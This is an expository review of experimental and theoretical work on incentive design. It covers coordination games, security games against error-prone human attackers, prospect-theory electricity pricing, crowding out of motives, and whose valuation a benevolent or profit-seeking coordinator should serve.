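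Goeree and Holt list the main theories of which equilibrium players choose. Some use only the payoffs, for example predicting the equilibrium that is best for everyone or the one that is safest when the other players are unpredictable. Others model how players learn. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) argued for an adaptive explanation, because uncertainty about the other players seemed to drive the results and the standard refinements of equilibrium did not explain them.

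Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether a coordinator can rescue a group that has already failed. Students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four "employees". Each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort in the group,

where B is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds B was 6. Raising effort from 0 to 10 then costs 50 for certain and brings a net gain of only 10 if all three colleagues do the same. It is worthwhile only for someone who thinks each colleague is at least 94% likely to follow. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

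From round 11, most groups received a higher bonus rate of 8, 10 or 14. The largest increase did not work best, even though a rate of 14 requires each colleague to be only 71% likely to follow. Among groups that had been stuck at zero, all four members were choosing 40 by round 20 in 8 of the 14 groups with a rate of 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 groups with a rate of 14. Groups whose rate stayed at 6 did not improve. Brandts and Cooper conclude that a raise works mainly as a signal that it is time for everyone to change. Groups did better when more of their members made a large jump in the first round after the raise.

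Ten groups then had their bonus rate cut from 14 back to 6. In eight of them, the lowest effort in the group had risen above zero by round 20, and four of these eight kept it at the same level after the cut. So the payoffs that had earlier led most groups to zero now sustained effort above zero in these four. This is hard to explain with a theory based only on current payoffs, and it partly supports the idea of paying extra once to move a group.

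The result also counts against both of the simpler assumptions. Not every group reached 40 from the start, which contradicts the optimistic assumption. Small raises often worked, even though zero effort is an equilibrium at every bonus rate in the experiment, which contradicts the pessimistic one. Small raises also cost the firm much less than large ones. When everyone chooses 40, the firm earns 1,220 per round at a rate of 8 and only 260 at a rate of 14.

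In a follow-up, *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) gave some groups a human manager after ten rounds at a bonus rate of 6. By then, the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the 86 groups. Managers chose the bonus rate each round, and depending on the treatment they could send employees no messages, send them messages, or send messages and receive replies.

Effort and earnings rose when managers could write to employees, and rose further when employees could reply, often with advice on how to approach the other employees. Without messages, the lowest effort averaged only 4.2 out of 40 after the managers took over, although those managers paid similar bonuses. On average, raising the bonus slightly reduced managers' profits, while the most effective kinds of message increased them by more than 30%. The best messages asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that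 everyone would gain and assured employees that they were well paid, whether or not they were.

Brandts and Cooper assigned the messaging treatments, so the effect of being able to communicate is well supported. The evidence on wording is weaker, because managers chose what to write and better managers may have written differently. Employees in the first study saw everyone's effort, so a few people could lead by example, whereas those in the second saw only the lowest effort, so anyone who worked harder after a raise had much less chance of influencing the others.

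How the coordinator divides its payments also matters, since divide and conquer came off worse in the experiments by Heijmans and Suetens.

### An experiment that could settle the question

These studies each vary one or two things, and the three views make different predictions only when an experiment combines them. Halac's game with five players, where the cost of joining falls from 5 to 1 as more players join, would be a good test. The experimenter could compare three sets of payments:

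- 1.1 to each player, a total of 5.5, which makes full participation one equilibrium among several
- 3.1 to each player, a total of 15.5
- ranked payments of 5.1, 4.1, 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1, also a total of 15.5, which make it the only equilibrium

Half the groups would first play ten rounds without payments, so that most got used to nobody joining. Half of each type would also receive a message asking everyone to join. If optimists are right, 1.1 each should be enough in every condition, and anything more is wasted. If pessimists are right, only the ranked payments should work reliably. If the outcome depends on the path of play, 1.1 each should work in fresh groups and perhaps after a message, but fail in groups with a history of staying out. Later rounds could cut every payment to 1.1 to see which groups keep joining.

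That makes 12 conditions. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from an 80% one takes roughly 40 groups per condition, so the experiment needs about 480 groups, or 2,400 people.

A second version should give the players a reason to prefer the other equilibrium, for example a prize of 0.5 each if nobody joins. Under the smallest payments, each player would then end up with only 0.1 if everyone joined. The first ranked payment would have to rise to 5.6 to keep its guarantee. Optimism is least credible in this case, and Brandts and Cooper did not test it in either of their studies, because their employees always gained from higher effort.

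## How far real players depart from best response

Every price and bonus described so far depends on a prediction of how people will respond. The simplest prediction is that everyone chooses the available action that is best for them. A model of biased or error-prone players is worth the extra effort only if it leads to incentives that work better. A coordinator can also avoid detailed prediction and choose incentives that limit the damage when people make mistakes.

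Most experiments that compare these approaches use security games. A leader, such as a police force, announces how often it will guard each target, and a follower sees these probabilities and chooses one target to attack. A higher chance of being caught makes a target less attractive. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols this way in 2007, with software designed for a perfectly rational attacker. The experimental results may not carry over to groups like the workshops, because the follower in a security game is an opponent who shares no benefit with the leader.

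### Attackers who choose the wrong gate

A leader that expects the attacker to respond perfectly usually spreads its guards until several targets look equally good to the attacker. It then counts on the attacker to choose the one that is best for the leader. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a study of deception in computer security, argues that such ties are a basic feature of these solutions. An attacker who slightly misjudges the odds can therefore choose a target that is much worse for the leader.

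Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested a more cautious design. The defender assumes that the attacker may choose any target within 2.5 points of the attacker's best, and plans for the choice that would be worst for the defender. The design can also allow for anchoring, here a tendency to assume that all targets are equally well guarded. Students in Los Angeles chose one of eight doors, three of which had guards. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point and earned $13.09 on average. Across all experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games.

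In one payoff table, when students saw the exact probabilities, the leader lost an average of 2.19 points with the design for perfect responders but only 0.33 with a design that allowed for both errors and anchoring. Allowing for anchoring helped even though these students had no need to guess the probabilities. The design for perfect responders beat the others in another payoff table, where the attacker's mistakes did the leader less harm, but Pita and colleagues later found settings for the cautious design that did better there too.

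Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, added designs based on prospect theory and quantal response. At least 80 online workers played each game, earning 1 cent per point. The researchers had already estimated the rationality parameter λ at 0.55 from the choices of a separate group of online workers. This value means that the group chose a gate worth 1 point less than another about 58% as often. Data from the Los Angeles students had given 0.76, which implies fewer errors.

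The quantal response designs did significantly better than the design for perfect responders in six of seven payoff tables, and better than the earlier cautious design in five. The table shows how well each model predicted choices in games not used to fit it. The last column measures the distance between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each gate, so smaller numbers are better.

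| Model | People who chose the gate it ranked first | Distance from actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect response | 33% | 0.76 |
| Prospect theory, standard parameters | 29% | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, fitted parameters | 29% | 0.81 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | 33% | 0.22 |
| Quantal response with a pull towards the least guarded gate | 35% | 0.21 |

Quantal response predicted an individual's choice no better than the perfect-response model, since both always rank the same gate first, but it better predicted how many people would choose a different gate. In one game, about 10% of people attacked a gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. The earlier cautious design had left this gate almost unguarded, and the leader lost 6 if an attack there succeeded.

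The comparison puts prospect theory at a disadvantage because these versions predict that everyone attacks the same gate. When Yang and colleagues let prospect-theory players make errors, the quantal response designs were significantly better in only four of the seven tables. Random error therefore seems to matter more in this game than the shape of the value function, but the results do not rule out a model that combines the two.

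This is also one of the few studies here to estimate loss aversion from people's choices. It estimated a loss factor of 2.2, close to the usual 2.25. But the fitted curve is a straight line for gains and flattens quickly for losses, so a gain of 10 points counts as 10 and a loss of 10 counts as 8.8. Losses outweigh equal gains only for amounts below about 7 points.

### Predicting mistakes or limiting their cost

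A model of players' errors can do harm when it is wrong. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, a method that uses no such model. If an attacker chooses a target that is 1 point worse for itself than its best one, MATCH lets the leader's expected payoff fall by at most 1 point. The leader can choose a limit other than 1. A limit of zero protects it fully against the worst choice, and a very high limit gives the same design as assuming perfect responders.

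In 100 new payoff tables, MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and worse in 6. The quantal response model failed a test of fit in 83 of the 100. Pita and colleagues then estimated the model's λ separately for 15 of the tables and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. Even against quantal response with these estimates, MATCH won in eight tables and lost in none. But all 15 came from the 42 where MATCH had already won, so this second comparison favoured it.

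Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random errors but changed what people respond to. In their model, a gate's attractiveness is

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

where the penalty is a negative number. People add up what they see on the screen instead of multiplying payoffs by probabilities. Ten percentage points more guarding reduces a gate's appeal as much as 2.7 fewer points of reward, however much is at stake there. The weights came from only 33 people playing ten games. The model passed the test of fit in 51% of 100 payoff tables, compared with 8% for standard quantal response.

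The next table counts the payoff tables in which one design did significantly better than the other.

| Comparison | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantal response, online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| New model, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| New model, MATCH tuned with the same model | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| New model, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| New model, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
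| New model, 24 targets, weights estimated again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were serving or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, so they made fewer errors but were far from perfect. The design that assumed perfect responders did worse against them than the new model's design in all 22 tables.

Together, these studies support planning for human error in games like these, but not relying on one model of it. The ranking changed when researchers changed the model, and MATCH came much closer when it used the same information. The exact form of the random errors may matter less. *Beyond Best Response* calculates that a design based on the logit rule still beats the design for perfect responders when the errors follow a different distribution. The gains are modest, though, and the paper's values of λ come from earlier human studies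 in physical security.

Learned models can also help when the leader sends messages. In an online game about stealing information from company computers, Cooney et al. found that players complied more often with signals designed from observed behaviour than with signals designed for rational attackers.

### Learning from too narrow a range of choices

Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones*, ran a similar test in which the leader learned over repeated rounds. Online workers played poachers who placed a snare in one of 25 areas of a park guarded by nine rangers. In each version, about 38 people played all five rounds, which took just over two weeks on average. In the first round, the rangers used a maximin strategy, which makes their worst possible result as good as it can be. The researchers then fitted each model to the poachers' choices and used it to set the next patrols.

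In the second round, the rangers did significantly worse with every existing model than they would have by keeping the maximin strategy. On one map, a version of the model by Nguyen and colleagues gave them an average of −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. The first round had not shown the poachers enough different levels of guarding. When fitted to that data, the original model even gave guarding a positive weight, meaning it predicted that more guarding would attract poachers. Rangers who acted on this would guard the same areas every time and leave the rest open.

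The coordinator that always paid both workshops the same subsidy similarly could not tell which of two explanations was right. The rangers' mistake did more harm because they acted confidently on a poor estimate. On one map, the model beat maximin from the third round on, but it needed all five rounds to make up the early loss.

People also changed their behaviour after seeing the results. On average, 75% of poachers who succeeded in one round chose a similar target in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. A new model by Kar and colleagues accounts for this reaction and gives less weight to early data. It did slightly better than maximin in the second round, averaging −0.10 on the same map, and better than all the alternatives over the five rounds.

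The fitted probability curves had the opposite shape to the one in prospect theory. People gave too little weight to low and medium chances of meeting a ranger and too much to high ones. This could be a problem for schemes like Sen and Ghosh's electricity lottery, which depends on households exaggerating a small chance of winning. However, people may weigh a chance of being caught differently from a chance of winning, so the retailer would have to test its own customers.

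### Estimating how carefully people choose

To find the actions that reveal most about a follower's costs, Chen and colleagues use Fisher information, which is high when a small change in an unknown number would noticeably change the probabilities of the responses. In each round, the leader does the following:

1. It estimates the follower's unknown cost parameters from all the responses so far.
2. It calculates how informative each of its possible actions would be if this estimate were right.
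3. It takes the most informative action, observes the response and starts again.

When several parameters are unknown, the leader can seek the most information overall or focus on the combination of parameters it knows least about. A second version also accounts for the cost of each action to the leader.

Suppose a workshop faces no shared penalty, has a nuisance of c·x²/2 from using x units, and receives a subsidy of s per unit. Under the logit rule, its use has an average of s/c and a variance of 1/(λc), if we ignore the limit at zero. The coordinator knows s, so it can estimate c from the average and then λ from the variance. If c and λ are both 1, one day at a subsidy of 6 gives about eight times as much information about c as one day at 2. It also costs nine times as much in subsidies, so a coordinator on a fixed budget would do slightly better with the smaller subsidy and more days.

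Chen and colleagues treat λ as known and test their method only in simulations. With real users, part of the spread in their choices could come from things the coordinator cannot see, such as a late delivery or a sick employee. The estimate of λ would then make users look more careless than they are.

MATCH does not require an estimate of λ, and the same idea works for the workshops. At (6, 4), user 1 loses 1.5·d² if it misses its best amount by d units. Suppose the coordinator loses 20·d², not counting subsidies, when the total misses 10 by d units. User 1's mistake then hurts the coordinator about 13 times as much as it hurts user 1. If the coordinator subtracts 18.5·(x1 − 6)² from user 1's subsidy, the two losses are equal and the payment at the target stays the same. The coordinator still has to know user 1's marginal cost at the target, and a user who misses 6 for a good reason is penalized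 heavily.

### Evidence from households

Field evidence is less useful for judging which model is right. In *Towards a Consumer-Centric Grid*, Saad, Glass and colleagues (2015) report that programmes encouraging households to shift their electricity use have fallen short of expectations, and they suggest that prospect theory may help explain why. But one of their examples, a household that won't put off heating on a cold day, may value warmth more than the payment, which is a private cost and not a mistake. They also cite the slow growth of residential solar power in the United States, from about 200 megawatts in 2010 to 1,000 in 2014. Total solar capacity grew only slightly faster in proportion, from about 1,000 to 6,000 megawatts.

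Lotteries have been used more in practice. Li, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Mean Field Games in Nudge Systems for Societal Networks*, list schemes that reward people for helping to prevent sales tax evasion in Brazil, Portugal and Taiwan, and for travelling on public transport at quieter times. They simulate groups of 50 Texan homes that earn lottery tickets by using less air conditioning at peak times. With a weekly prize of $15, a change of about 1°C saves the electricity company roughly $80 a week per group. The lottery also gives the company about 20% more profit than fixed rewards. The usage and price data are real, but Li and colleagues assume that households follow prospect theory, so the simulation does not test whether they do.

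A rebate offered to real customers in California had weak results. Households got 20% off their summer bill if they used at least 20% less electricity than the summer before. *Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies* (Koichiro Ito, 2015) found that the rebate had no effect on use near the coast and cut use by about 4% inland. Rational households could respond this weakly, because a household whose use had risen for other reasons might find the target out of reach and ignore the rebate. The group schemes in Segerson's review have been more successful, but those results do not separate loss aversion or risk aversion from other reasons for responding.

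### When payments weaken other motives

In all the models so far, a payment for an action can only make that action more attractive. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found exceptions. In *A Fine Is a Price*, they studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

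In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), pairs of pupils collected donations for charity. Pairs who heard only a speech about the importance of the work collected about 239 shekels on average. Those who were also promised 1% of the amount they collected averaged 154, and those promised 10% averaged 219.

The usual explanation is that a payment crowds out other motives, such as guilt or pride in helping. Suppose the workshops already take a total of 8 units instead of 7.5 because their owners feel that wasting wind power is wrong. This feeling has the same effect as a subsidy of 1.33 per unit. If a real subsidy of 1 replaces it, the total falls to 7.875, so the coordinator would have been better off paying nothing or much more. If the feeling does not return when the subsidy ends, the total falls to 7.5.

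Crowding out can occur even when people are rational. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents may have learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. A rational parent could use this information, but models that assume players already know the whole game leave it out.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's concern for others and, less often, strengthened it. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) compared appeals to save electricity with higher peak-time prices in a field experiment with Japanese households. The appeals cut use by about 8% at first, but the effect soon faded. The higher prices cut it by 14–17%, and households went on using less after the experiment ended. Because responses to incentives vary, a coordinator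 should try a small payment on part of the group before offering it to everyone.

### Testing the models on a shared benefit

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues have tested their prospect-theoretic methods only in numerical examples. Their electricity game would be good to try on people, because the three kinds of user described earlier require very different prices. Suppose the coordinator wants the two users to buy a total of 7 units in advance, and purchases can't be negative. The table shows the total each model predicts.

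| Price in advance | Risk-neutral users | Loss-averse users | Exponential users, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 45.35 | 0 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 51 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If real pairs buy about 7 units at a price of 41, the coordinator does not need a model of biased users. If they do so only at 45.35, loss aversion is worth designing for. If it takes a price of 51, users are extremely risk-averse, and an ordinary expected-utility model would predict that just as well. Testing for decision weights would take a separate experiment in which the later price has the same average but a small chance of being extreme. The users should also risk money they have earned, because people may care less about losing money the experimenter gave them.

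Under quantal response, if the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by four, the variance of each risk-neutral user's choices should fall to about a quarter of its original value, as long as the choices stay away from the limits. If the variance stays the same, it probably comes from something other than careless choice.

Researchers could test a robust design by setting the incentives for a new group with no earlier data and seeing whether that design loses less than the others when the users' behaviour fits none of the models. They should include some groups that receive no payment and some that receive a very small one. If the small payment moved the total further from the target, the coordinator would have to account for crowding out before relying on any of these prices.

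## Whose valuation the coordinator should serve

A coordinator that knew exactly how its players respond to every price would still have to decide which outcome is best for them. In the electricity game, user 1 needs 7 units, and buying all of them at the uncertain later price costs 280 on average. If user 1 is as cautious as the exponential users, it would pay up to 347 for certain to avoid that risk. A coordinator that cares about user 1 has to decide whether to go by user 1's average cost or by how user 1 values the gamble.

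### Why researchers assume a rational coordinator

The legal and ethical duties that Krishnan K.S. and colleagues cite are a good reason for a coordinator to judge its own risks calmly. A public utility shouldn't turn down a good investment because its director hates losing money. But these duties don't determine how the utility should value its customers' risks. A coordinator can be perfectly rational and still try to give its users what they value most. It may also have duties to others. The directors of a private company, for example, answer to its owners.

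El Rahi, Etesami and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Price Uncertainty in Prosumer-Centric Energy Trading*, model a power company that sets prices to maximise its profit. Its customers are households with solar panels and batteries, which judge gains and losses as prospect theory describes. In simulations with nine households, the company earned up to 15% less when it wrongly assumed that they were rational. The company therefore has good reason to study its customers' biases. The simulations track only the load on the grid and the company's profit, so they don't show whether the households gain or lose when the company takes those biases into account.

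Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, give a different reason for a risk-neutral planner, which is that it operates over a longer period than any driver. Their drivers choose routes by average delay plus γ times the variance, while the planner counts only the average. On networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, the drivers' caution multiplies the total average delay by at most 1 + γκ, where κ is the highest ratio of variance to average delay on any road. If γκ is 0.2, caution adds at most 20% to that delay.

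The planner counts this 20% as waste, but the drivers may not. A driver with a train to catch may prefer a reliable 33-minute road to one that averages 30 minutes but sometimes takes an hour. Delays average out over a city's traffic, but a single long delay can still make that driver miss the train.

### Two objectives for the electricity coordinator

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues let the coordinator set one advance price p, between 1 and 50, and try two objectives. The first rewards closeness to the users' forecasts and a high price:

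−(x1 − 7)² − (x2 − 4)² + 2p²

The second objective, which they call economic efficiency, is the sum of the users' expected payoffs without the value function. For exponential users, the best price is 50 under the first objective and 1 under the second. They conclude that irrationality raises prices under the first objective and lowers them under the second.

The two-user example does not show this, because risk-neutral users would face the same two prices. If they share the shortfall equally, each buys 2(p − 40) units less than its forecast, and the first objective becomes −8(p − 40)² + 2p². This peaks at a price of 53.3, so a coordinator that can charge at most 50 charges 50. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues acknowledge that the two prices are equal whenever the limit is below this peak. In the second objective, the gains and losses from departing from the forecasts cancel out, leaving 20 −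 11p, so the lowest price is best for risk-neutral users too.

The conclusion can still hold in other versions of the game. Without the limit of 50, the first objective peaks at about 66.7 for exponential users, well above 53.3. If a third user also expects to use 4 units, the best price under the second objective is about 38.3 for risk-neutral users but still 1 for exponential users. This is because risk-neutral users respond to a very low price by buying so much that the shared penalty offsets their gains, while exponential users, who are more cautious, stop earlier. In the two-user game at a price of 1, expected payoffs total 1,089 for exponential users and 9 for risk-neutral ones.

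Neither objective describes well what a coordinator should want. The 2p² term in the first objective rewards a high price whether or not anybody buys. At a price of 50, risk-neutral users would sell the coordinator 29 units in advance, and it would lose 290 on average if it traded at the later price itself. The second objective leaves out the coordinator's gains and losses. At a price of 1, exponential users buy 47 units that cost the coordinator 40 each on average, so it loses 1,833 for them to gain 1,089.

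If the coordinator adds its own average profit or loss to the users' payoffs, all payments between the coordinator and the users cancel out, and only the shared penalty still depends on the price. The penalty is zero when everyone buys exactly their forecast, which both kinds of user do at a price of 40 if they share any shortfall equally.

| Objective for the two-user game | Best price, risk-neutral users | Best price, exponential users |
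|---|---|---|
| Closeness plus price term, limit of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Closeness plus price term, no limit | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Users' expected payoffs, prices from 1 to 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Users' expected payoffs plus the coordinator's profit | 40 | 40 |

With the last objective, it doesn't matter whose valuation the coordinator uses, because at a charge of 40 the users bear no risk, so their average payoffs and their own valuations agree. In this game, the disagreement over valuations matters when the coordinator charges a different amount.

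In other games, bias can reverse the effect of a price. *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (2018) studies users with prospect-theory preferences who share a resource that may fail. If the resource becomes more valuable as more people use it and the users' preferences differ, a higher tax can increase total use. If use causes congestion, a higher tax always reduces total use. So a regulator can't assume that a tax that works on one shared system will work on another.

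### Profiting from caution

A coordinator that wanted only profit would not charge 40. The next table shows its most profitable price for the three kinds of user described earlier, assuming it buys all their electricity at the later price.

| Users | Most profitable price | Units sold in advance | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 41.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Loss-averse | 44.8 | 11 | 53 |
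| Exponential, k = 0.1 | 50 | 9.3 | 93 |

The coordinator earns about 12 times as much from exponential users as from risk-neutral ones. User 1 pays about 61 more on average than it would by buying everything later, so if its caution is a mistake, the coordinator is charging it for that mistake.

If user 1's caution is a real preference, the coordinator is selling it insurance at a very high price. Leaving the shared penalty aside, user 1 considers its position at a price of 50 as bad as a certain cost of 347. It values having no advance purchase the same way, so the coordinator keeps practically the whole value of the insurance. User 1 can wait and buy later throughout, but this does little to protect it.

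Some customers choose to pay more than they need to. *Uncertain Demand, Consumer Loss Aversion, and Flat-Rate Tariffs* (Herweg and Mierendorff, 2013) models loss-averse consumers who don't know how much they will use. In this model, they may prefer a flat rate even if it doesn't minimise their expected bill. A flat rate is the seller's most profitable two-part tariff when an extra unit is cheap to supply, loss aversion is strong and demand varies a lot.

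Sen and Ghosh's lottery for solar electricity raises the same issue, because a ticket that costs the retailer 1 on average can feel worth about 12 to a household. If giving up a unit of electricity costs the household 5, it accepts the ticket and loses 4 on average, while the retailer saves 4 compared with paying it 5 for certain. The scheme may still do good if the extra solar power reduces pollution, but the households that misjudge the odds most bear the largest share of the cost.

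### Correcting mistakes

According to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), for about two centuries economists who wanted to maximise welfare treated overruling people's choices as outside their subject. This changed in the early 2000s, as evidence accumulated that people make systematic mistakes.

Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, want the government to use taxes to correct such mistakes. They distinguish the utility that guides a person's decisions from the utility the person experiences. The behavioural wedge is the difference between the two for the next unit, measured in money.

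Their example is a smoker who buys one pack a day and overlooks $10.50 of the future health cost of each pack. If the price rises by $1, the smoker pays about $1 more a day but smokes 0.14 fewer packs, which avoids 0.14 × $10.50 = $1.47 of overlooked health costs. The smoker is $0.47 a day better off. A rational smoker would lose about $1 a day from the same price rise.

A wedge also arises when people overlook part of a tax or subsidy, as when both workshops in the example treated each 1 of subsidy as worth 0.80. A higher rate corrects this if everyone overlooks the same share. But if one workshop notices more of the tax or subsidy than the other, no single rate is right for both, and Farhi and Gabaix show that a direct limit on quantities can work better.

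The wedge is hard to measure. When user 1 pays 50 for its last advance unit, it saves 40 on average and reduces its own penalty by 0.43. The wedge is 9.57 per unit if user 1's caution is a mistake and zero if it is a preference. User 1 buys the same amount in both cases, so we can't tell which is right from its purchases at this price.

### Respecting consistent choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that ranks options for a person using only that person's choices, rather than a hidden "true utility" that contradicts them. One option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the rule gives no ranking.

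Suppose a household accepts any fixed price up to 44 when the offer shows average prices, and any price up to 49 when it warns about price spikes. The information shown with the offer is what Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition, a feature of the choice that affects behaviour but should not matter to a planner. By their rule, the household is better off with a fixed price below 44 than with waiting, and better off waiting if the fixed price is above 49. Between 44 and 49 the rule does not rank the two options, and a profit-seeking coordinator would set its price in that range.

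The rule also can't detect a mistake that people make every time. If a household misreads its bill under every description, its choices are consistent and the rule accepts them. Bernheim and Rangel would let the planner exclude some choices, such as those people make in confusing or manipulative settings. But somebody has to decide which settings are confusing, and that decision can require the judgement about true preferences that the rule was meant to avoid. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want objective criteria for any exclusion.

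A planner may be able to choose a policy without deciding whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, represent that judgement as a number in the calculation and ask whether a policy's effect on welfare depends on it. Many German workers retire exactly at the official "normal" retirement age, which they seem to use as a reference point. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year improves welfare under either judgement. If loss aversion is a bias, the change corrects a tendency to retire too early. If it is a preference, workers feel better about their years of leisure when they compare them with a later retirement age. Large payments for retiring later, however, may be justified if loss aversion is a bias but can reduce welfare if it is a preference.

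Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, similarly find that a benevolent planner who is unsure which choices reveal people's real preferences, and who dislikes this uncertainty, should value policies that work reasonably well whichever choices reveal them. A price of 40 in the electricity game is such a policy.

### Limiting the coordinator

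Both approaches assume the coordinator means well. Farhi and Gabaix acknowledge that a government may misunderstand people's motives, may not be benevolent and may face political constraints, but they leave these problems out of their analysis. Someone who takes these problems seriously would rather restrict the coordinator's powers than advise it on whose valuation to use.

*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) gives a simple model of the danger. A decision-maker can impose one of two options on another person, and scores each option by

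φ × (her own preference) + (1 − φ) × (what she believes the other person prefers),

where a preferred option counts as 1 and the other as 0. If the two disagree, her own favourite scores φ and the other person's scores 1 − φ. She will impose her own favourite over the other person's whenever φ is above one half, and she may believe that she is helping.

In the electricity game, the obvious restriction is a lower price cap. The existing cap of 50 equals the highest possible later price, so it gives almost no protection. A cap of 42 would cut the coordinator's profit from exponential users from 93 to about 22. It would not affect a coordinator serving risk-neutral users, whose most profitable price is 41.4. The regulator does not need to know whether the users are biased or how cautious they are.

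But it does need to know the average later price. If that average rose to 45 and the limit stayed at 42, the coordinator would lose money on every advance unit and might stop offering a fixed price. Cautious users would lose insurance they value. A small company may also need to charge more than the average because it can't easily absorb a run of expensive days. A limit that follows wholesale prices, plus a margin for risk, would address both problems, although the regulator and the company would argue about the margin.

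### What evidence can decide

Farhi and Gabaix describe three ways to measure a bias. Researchers can compare choices in clear and confusing settings, ask people what they think they are paying, or estimate the size of the mistake with a detailed model of behaviour. The first method is the most useful for studying the electricity users because it can separate misunderstanding from preference without assuming how people feel about risk.

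Suppose a company offers user 1 its 7 units a day at a fixed price of 45. On any one day, waiting might cost the household 35 more than buying at the fixed price, and the household may consider only that. Over a year, the fixed price costs 114,975, while waiting costs 102,200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,300 if prices on different days are independent. The household would then almost certainly save money by waiting. Real electricity prices can stay high for weeks, so the actual risk would be larger, but past prices would show how large.

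An experimenter could show some randomly chosen households the daily price and others a table of yearly bills, then compare the highest fixed price each group accepts. If the first group accepted up to 49 and the second only up to 41, most of the caution would have come from looking at one day at a time, and a coordinator could reasonably treat it as a mistake. If the second group also accepted 49, their caution would be much harder to call a mistake, because some households may have no savings to cover a high bill in a bad month. A coordinator that served only their average payoff would ignore that need.

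Regulators can also compare the profit per unit on fixed-price contracts with the cost of bearing the price risk, to check whether companies exploit customers' caution. They cannot determine by experiment how much of the value of insurance a company should be allowed to keep.
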